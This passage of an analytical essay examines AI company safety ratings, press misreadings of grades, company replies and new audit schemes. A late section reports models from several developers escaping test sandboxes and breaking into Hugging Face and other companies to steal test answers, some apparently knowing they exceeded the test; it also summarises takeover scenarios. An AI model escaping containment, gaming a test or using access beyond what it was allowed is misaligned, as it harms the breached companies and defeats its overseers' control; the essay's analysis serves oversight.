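which is the whole of the change. The panel's membership also changed between the editions, so the fall may have nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct.

The Institute nonetheless put a downward arrow next to OpenAI in the July 2026 scorecard. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points and Alibaba Cloud lost 0.11, but neither got an arrow because neither crossed a grade threshold. Enterprise DNA, a business advice site, correctly told its readers that OpenAI had "slipped from C+", but few of them would guess that Google DeepMind's score had fallen more.

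### Mistakes in the July 2026 report

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results but a C+ in the text just above it, with the same score of 2.28. The table is right, because 2.28 is below the threshold for a C+. The C+ could be left over from the previous edition, or a staff member may have rounded to the nearest letter.

The Future of Life Institute also writes that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety. This is true, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, and Krishan repeated the C- in his article on the results. In its summary of the method, the Institute refers to eight companies and then lists nine. It corrected the company count in the web edition but did not change the C-.

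A less obvious mistake is in the definition of Governance & Accountability. The Institute defines this domain as how openly companies share information and whether their public messaging fits responsible governance, but that describes Information Sharing. The four governance indicators concern company structure and whistleblowing, so anyone who relied on the definition would misunderstand what Anthropic's B measures.

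None of these errors changes a grade. They matter mostly because reporters on a deadline work from the summary, and few will check it against a table of 54 domain grades.

### Company grades as verdicts on products

The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* is about the December 2025 edition. Nobody quoted in the article calls an AI the most harmful, though the quotation marks in the headline suggest that somebody did. The article is mainly about catastrophic risk, but according to its photo caption, researchers rated apps like ChatGPT and Gemini.

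If any company's grades supported the headline, xAI's did. It got the only F for Current Harms in that edition, although it ranked fourth overall. Readers would probably assume the headline meant Alibaba Cloud's AI, because the article puts that company last, but Alibaba Cloud got a D+ in that domain, the same as Meta and DeepSeek.

A poor grade is a good reason to doubt a developer's preparations, but it doesn't show how the developer's chatbot will answer a question about medication. The United Nations University made a similar jump from grades to everyday use when it wrote about the first edition. It asked whether people should rely on AI in matters of life and death if even the best developers cannot promise that it is safe. It also wrote that some firms "excel", though the best grade that year was a C.

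Other outlets made the opposite mistake and left out present harm. The headline on Kulp's article calls the Index "an existential safety index", though the article lists other domains. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) describes both SaferAI's ratings and the Index as assessments of how firms prepare for catastrophic risks such as bioterrorism. That description is right for SaferAI's ratings, but the Index also has a domain that covers suicides and sexual deepfakes.

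### What first place and an F mean

Independent experts gave Anthropic the best overall grade of nine AI companies, a C+. Krishan opens his article by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to these experts, which is a stronger claim than they made. He also reports the C+, but uses the high rank mainly to draw a contrast with the reported link between Claude and the Minab strike. The contrast seems less strange if the rank is read as "least bad of nine".

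On 18 November 2026, four months after Anthropic came first, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the Center had signed a joint statement against the company's safety branding. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about it. The Center also runs the benchmark dashboard used in the Index, on which Anthropic's model had the safest average of the eight with results. That result is compatible with the statement because the dashboard tests a finished model, while the statement is about what the company is trying to build next.

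The Institute is partly responsible for these readings. It writes that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", as if the score measured safety itself. Max Tegmark, its chair, wondered to Krishan why the top three companies are "good at safety", although reviewers had found no explicit safety strategy at any of them. The Institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), put a change of rank in its headline.

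An F is just as easy to misread. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an overall F in July 2026, for different reasons. Reviewers of xAI had reports of millions of sexualised images. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey, so their Fs partly reflect how little they disclosed. DeepSeek got the same D- for Current Harms as Meta, which ranked fourth, so DeepSeek's overall F is no evidence that its products do more harm than Meta's.

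The same problem affects SaferAI's ratings. Chow (2024) called xAI the "worst offender" in the first edition, where it scored 0%. The zero probably meant that SaferAI had found nothing it could credit, not that xAI had done something wrong, as most people would take "offender" to mean. By July 2025 xAI had published a draft framework and scored 18%. It had certainly written more down, but it had not necessarily become safer.

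eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story from the news agency AFP about the July 2026 edition, says that all nine companies are failing on existential threats. In the loose sense of the word, the reviewers would agree. In the sense of the grading scale, six companies failed and three got a D or a D+. The story also swaps two companies, listing DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth, although it correctly places xAI in seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek, a few paragraphs earlier.

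### Apparent declines and a mix-up of editions

In July 2025 TIME reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower with SaferAI than in October 2024, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google. Between the two ratings, SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and system cards. TIME said that the method had become more detailed and that this explained some of the differences. But "more detailed" poorly describes a change that removed whole kinds of evidence, and readers would still think that both companies had mostly got worse.

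Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, explained Google's score to TIME by saying that the company does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. Under the old rules, that research could have helped its score. The fall in Anthropic's score was at least partly real, because the company had weakened its commitments on insider threats.

Semafor made the error more plainly, saying that SaferAI "ran the same analysis" in both years and that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, whose earlier score was twice Meta's. According to TIME, Meta rose from 14% to 22%. Some of that rise may well be improvement, but nobody can tell how much by subtracting one score from the other.

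The TIME article also quotes Tegmark, who wanted the Index to show people who is "not just talking the talk" but "also walking the walk". The next few paragraphs cover SaferAI's scores, which are based entirely on companies' written promises, so a reader could mistake Anthropic's 35% for a measure of its conduct. Tegmark's description is only partly right even for the Index, because its reviewers grade written policies as well as conduct.

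Some misreadings are simple reporting errors. Asianet News' *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025) reported the previous edition's grades on 3 December 2025, the day the new edition came out. Its headline listed an F for DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute had given them those grades in July, but in December it gave both a D and failed no company overall. The story came from Stocktwits, a site for small investors, and also reported investor sentiment about Anthropic and OpenAI. In the same week, Axios reported that OpenAI had an A or B for governance, when it had a C+.

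Some coverage is more careful. eWEEK gave the exact scores of the top three companies and warned that the scores are "not certifications of how safely individual models perform". It described the Index as more useful for judging how a supplier is governed than for ranking products. It also noted that the evidence stopped on 3 June 2026. Readers can easily forget that cutoff when a grade from July is still the latest available in December.

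### How companies have replied

Companies have mostly answered with general statements. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it works with independent experts to build strong safeguards and rigorously tests its models. Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework. Neither statement addresses the complaint that no company has a credible plan for controlling far more capable AI. xAI replied to Reuters with "Legacy media lies", which The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* described as an apparently automated response. The other six companies did not immediately reply to Reuters.

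Google DeepMind made a more specific objection in July 2025, when it told TIME that the two ratings did not account for all of its safety efforts. This is correct about SaferAI, which deliberately leaves out research. The objection is weaker against the Index, because the Institute surveys companies, which lets them describe what outsiders have missed, and Google DeepMind completed the next survey.

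Mistral told AFP that the Index does not suit its approach to developing models. It also argued to Axios that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it. This is a serious point about concentration of power, a problem the Institute admits its tests miss. But Tegmark told AFP that the Institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey and got no response. The Institute publishes the replies in full, so the survey would have been a good place for Mistral to make its argument.

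Answering the survey may raise a company's score, but the evidence is mixed. Google DeepMind's score rose by 0.32 in the edition when it began to reply, and Meta's rose by 0.22, while xAI's fell by 0.52 when it stopped. But Anthropic gained only 0.03 when it began to reply, and DeepSeek, which answered neither of the last two surveys, lost 0.55 between them. None of these figures separates the effect of replying from changes in the panel and in the companies' own conduct.

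### Buyers, investors and lawmakers

Enterprise DNA recommends the Index to business leaders who are deciding which AI suppliers to trust with their operations and customer data. The overall grade is poorly suited to this. User privacy is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would count for

1/6 × 1/9 = 1/54,

or less than 2% of the grade. A buyer would learn more by following eWEEK's advice to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where it exists, their procedures for incidents, and an explanation of any safety commitments they have changed.

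Investors have their own safety concerns. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its plans to go public until it had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development. Anthropic had the best grade in the Index, which covers much the same subjects. But being ahead of eight rivals doesn't show investors whether a company could cause or suffer a disaster, which requires an absolute judgement.

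Companies could also easily use the ranking in advertising. Anthropic could accurately describe its result as "first of nine companies on safety" or as a "C+", and its marketing department would likely choose the first. Meta, lower in the table, could truthfully say that it had risen two places and leave out its D+.

The Institute itself uses the results to argue for regulation. Tegmark told Krishan that voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough", and his colleague Sabina Nong said that companies would keep taking back their promises. The Institute also asks regulators how it could make the Index more useful to them. For a lawmaker, the overall letter is probably the least useful part, because a C+ doesn't point to a specific rule. The finding that no company ran a human uplift trial on the model in the Index is more useful, since a legislature could require such trials.

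### Whether ratings change what companies do

These ratings are meant to make companies compete for better grades. When the first edition came out, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told TIME that such initiatives could encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches. Tegmark said in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may be right, but he chairs the organisation that publishes the Index. His evidence was that more than half of the companies now take part, which shows that they care about the result, or at least about how they look.

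The Institute's own recommendations provide a better test. In December 2025 it listed improvements that each company could make with "relatively modest effort". Seven months passed between the cut-off dates for that edition and the next, and most of the advice was still outstanding:

| Company | Advice in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Make danger thresholds measurable | Institute repeats the advice |
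| Google DeepMind | Make thresholds measurable and clarify who acts on them | Institute repeats both points |
| xAI | Broaden its risk tests | Institute repeats the advice |
| Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy | None has published either |
| Meta | Answer the survey and improve its risk tests | Answered the survey and ran more tests |

Seven months is long enough to publish a whistleblowing policy but a short time to rebuild a testing programme. Meta is the best example of a company that did what the Institute asked, but the Index may not be the reason. The Institute connects the longer safety frameworks at Meta and four other companies with approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, and those deadlines could also have prompted more testing.

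The Index has its strongest claim to have changed something in whistleblowing. To answer the survey, companies have had to write down their policies. As of December 2025, Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon, and by July 2026 both it and OpenAI had done so. Google DeepMind shared details of its policy through the survey, which Tegmark mentioned to Kulp as an improvement. But reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. At Google DeepMind, for instance, they noted complaints of retaliation.

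The longer record of the Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggests that companies respond to ratings when they have little to lose. They disclosed a good deal of new information to the Stanford team during the 2024 edition. Yet in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Stanford CRFM found them opaque about their training data, including whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. They may be withholding this information because it could help someone sue them.

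A rating can affect a company's decisions only if the company loses something by making a bad one. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and kept its C+ and first place. The decision still got attention, because the Institute criticized it in a paragraph of its written findings and Axios made it the headline. That paragraph probably hurt Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta more than their grades did.

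## Arguments for one combined grade and for separate grades

A combined grade is easier for the press to report than separate grades. The Future of Life Institute, which gives each company six domain grades and an overall letter grade, wants general audiences as well as specialists to follow its results. Few newspapers would print all 54 domain grades, but a reporter can fit an overall grade such as "C+" into a headline.

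The simplest argument for combining present harm and catastrophic risk in one grade is that it keeps the result short. But two grades are nearly as short, and most parents can understand a school report that grades maths and history separately. The other arguments for one grade are about how the two kinds of harm are connected.

### Whether care in one area predicts care in the other

How a company handles present harm may show how careful it is in general. If a developer releases an image generator without checking whether it will undress people in photographs, a rater might expect the same developer to skip checks on biological weapons. Present harm would then be useful evidence about catastrophic risk, for which there are no past accidents to study.

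xAI fits this argument well. It got an F for Current Harms largely because of Grok's sexualised images, and it also released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share.

The July 2026 grades give mixed evidence on whether companies that do better on present harm also do better on catastrophic risk (the average of Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind beat the other six companies on both. Among those six, 11 of the 15 possible pairs have no tie on either kind of harm. In six of the 11, the company that did better on present harm also did better on catastrophic risk, which is about what chance would produce. In the other five, it did worse. For example, Z.ai beat Meta on present harm but trailed it on catastrophic risk.

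Nine companies are too few to settle the question. The correlation between the two sets of grades is 0.69, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 0.05 to 0.93. For the lower six companies it runs from −0.84 to 0.78, so the correlation among them could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Both intervals understate the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes the companies are a random sample, while the Institute chose them mainly for the strength of their models.

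Adding more companies would be of limited help, because a company's wealth or openness could raise both its grades even if it had no general habit of care. A better test would be to follow companies over several years and check whether those with poor records on present harm were later found to have cut corners on dangerous abilities.

A related argument is that the same governance protects against both present and catastrophic harm. An employee worried about a model's answers on virology would need a way to report the concern and a manager with the authority and willingness to act on it, as did the OpenAI staff who reportedly flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations.

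Governance & Accountability grades have a correlation of 0.77 with grades for present harm and 0.94 with grades for catastrophic risk. These correlations are a good reason to assess governance once and count it towards both, but they don't require a rater to average everything else.

### Small harms that add up

Present harms might also cause a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In the decisive version, a single event causes this, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative version, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a serious problem.

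The paper illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into most household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, disinformation hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars, an outcome that none of the earlier problems could have caused alone.

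Kasirzadeh argues that separate frameworks for social and catastrophic risks can let damage build up unnoticed. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest argument that today's AI could affect the risk of catastrophe from sources people already worry about.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But the world largely recovered, so the pandemic is better evidence that damage can spread than that it would be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh thinks monitoring and simulations could help, but accepts that they need a lot of development.

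If the accumulative argument is right, raters should examine both kinds of harm together, but not necessarily average the scores. A company whose products do a lot of damage now would also be adding to the risk of catastrophe, so a rater should mark it down for both. In an average, a good plan for controlling future AI can make up for a bad record on deepfakes.

Kasirzadeh also wants different oversight for the two paths, with central control over the most advanced systems for one and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings for the other. A company rating could contribute only a little to that network, because accumulation depends on the combined effect of every company's products, and the Index has no indicator for some of the main problems in the 2040 scenario, such as mass unemployment.

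### What one letter hides

One argument for separate grades is that raters can be more confident about present harm than about catastrophic risk, and a single grade doesn't show the difference. A rater can be fairly sure that Grok made sexualised images, because the images were public, but nobody can be nearly as sure that a company's plan would stop a future model from escaping. Averaging also lets a good grade for one kind of harm offset a bad grade for the other.

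The weights are the hardest part to defend, because they depend on a value judgement. Evidence can't establish how much a death today should count against a small chance of billions of deaths later. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Someone who agreed with the editorial would give catastrophic risk little or no weight. Someone else might reply that a worse outcome deserves attention at a lower probability. AI Lab Watch gives present harm no weight.

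The Future of Life Institute had to take a position somewhere between these views, and readers who accept its overall grade also accept that position, probably without noticing.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Some critics say warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. If so, a rating that gives at least half its weight to catastrophic risk could make the problem worse.

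Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short introduction. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be.

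In one study, headlines about existential risk made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Hoes and Gilardi call the effects on immediate harms mixed, which is more cautious than their paper's title.

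The experiments also measured only what people thought after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether a focus on existential risk takes funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harm. Regulators with fixed budgets have to choose between risks, even if survey participants can worry more about all of them.

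*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another version of the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present problems. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made people more worried about extinction. However, it accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

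The experiments weaken one reason for raters to leave out catastrophic risk. They provide little evidence on whether to publish one grade or two, because no participant saw a grade. But the answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups in a statistical analysis, which suggests that the public can distinguish between them. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and two grades side by side would suit that view at least as well as one.

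### Models that broke into real companies

A single incident can be hard to classify as either present harm or catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test. They also broke into other companies. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that nobody had told them to do this, and that they were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

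Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, beginning as early as April. The Center for AI Safety reported in its next newsletter that Meta later found its models had done the same. It also reported that some of OpenAI's models had apparently recognised that they were going beyond the test but continued anyway.

These incidents are present harm, because real companies suffered break-ins, and also evidence about catastrophic risk, because the models got out of their developers' control. The damage seems to have been limited, so a rater who counted only harm done might treat the break-ins as fairly minor, while one concerned with catastrophe could reasonably treat them as some of the most important evidence of the year.

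The break-ins did not affect the Index's July grades because they came to light after 3 June, its cutoff date for evidence. Some had already happened by then, but the companies had not noticed them.

The incidents are probably the best argument for assessing both kinds of harm together, since the same failures of isolation and monitoring caused the damage and the loss of control. They are a much weaker argument for averaging the grades. If reviewers responded by lowering Anthropic's grades for Current Harms and Existential Safety by a full letter, its overall grade would still be a C+, but readers would easily notice the two domain grades falling to a C- and an F.

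The break-ins also complicate the argument about diligence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta came first, second and fourth in the Index. Their models may have been more capable of break-ins, and Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them. A company that has reported no incidents may be safer, or it may not have checked.

### Domain grades and minimum standards

The simplest alternative is to publish the domain grades without an overall one. A good grade could then no longer offset a bad one, and the Institute would not have to decide how much each domain matters. But journalists might well calculate an average. Reviewers would also still weight the indicators within each domain, and the virology test would still be in Current Harms.

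A compromise would be to publish two headline grades. Using the July 2026 letters and the Institute's practice of rounding down, they would be roughly:

| Company | Present harm | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C |
| OpenAI | C | C- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | D- | D |
| Z.ai | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

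Separate grades for present harm and catastrophic risk would show readers that Meta and Z.ai have different problems, which their overall grades of D+ and D- do not show. Each grade would still be an average, and the Institute would have to decide how to treat governance and information sharing. Ratings that cover only one kind of harm do not require that decision, but they appear at different times and cover different companies.

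A rater could also require a minimum grade in every domain. With a minimum of D, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have passed in July 2026. With a minimum of C, no company would have passed, because none got more than a D+ for Existential Safety. Choosing the minimum is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights, though readers would find it easier to see and dispute.

Minimum standards suit regulators and buyers, who have to make yes-or-no decisions, but they do less to encourage companies to improve. A company far below the standard gains nothing from a small improvement, and one just above it has little reason to improve further.

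### Independent audits

None of these changes would improve the evidence, much of which comes from the companies themselves. An auditor with access to internal records could check it.

Financial auditors distinguish between levels of assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does some checks and reports that nothing suggested a serious error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor checks enough to say that the accounts are sound. Raters of AI companies could similarly state beside each grade whether it depends on the company's own statements, an outsider's review of documents or an inspection of the company's systems. This would show how far to trust a grade, but raters would still have to decide which harms to grade and how to weight them.

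Two American schemes will soon put auditors inside AI companies, though neither sets out graded levels of this kind. Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The White House is relying on a voluntary accord from September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

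| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law, with fines of $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Voluntary |
| Timing | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Companies | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI in Duball's list) |
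| Auditor's task | Check compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | "Monitor model safety" |

The fines in the Illinois column come from Latham & Watkins (2026), and the rest comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. To protect the auditor's independence, the act also bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, although the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important departures and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

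This would fill a gap in SaferAI's ratings, which record what companies promise but not whether they keep those promises. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check each company against its own standards. A company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with strict promises, so readers would still need someone to grade the framework. The law also defines catastrophic risk much as California's does. Most present harm falls outside that definition, and July's break-ins probably would too.

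Companies will also choose and pay their auditors. Gabriel Weil argues, according to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, that such payments encourage private verifiers to grade leniently and that mandatory insurance would be a better model. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on an audit's results helps, but a company could still decline to rehire a strict auditor the next year.

The White House will have auditors in place sooner but has settled less about their work. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies will also announce a process for controls to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". These controls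 are directly relevant to the break-ins, but not to a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

Five of the six signatories have a company in the Index. The four companies in the Index that have not published a safety framework are not part of the accord, so the accord will not produce audits of the companies whose preparations outsiders know least about.
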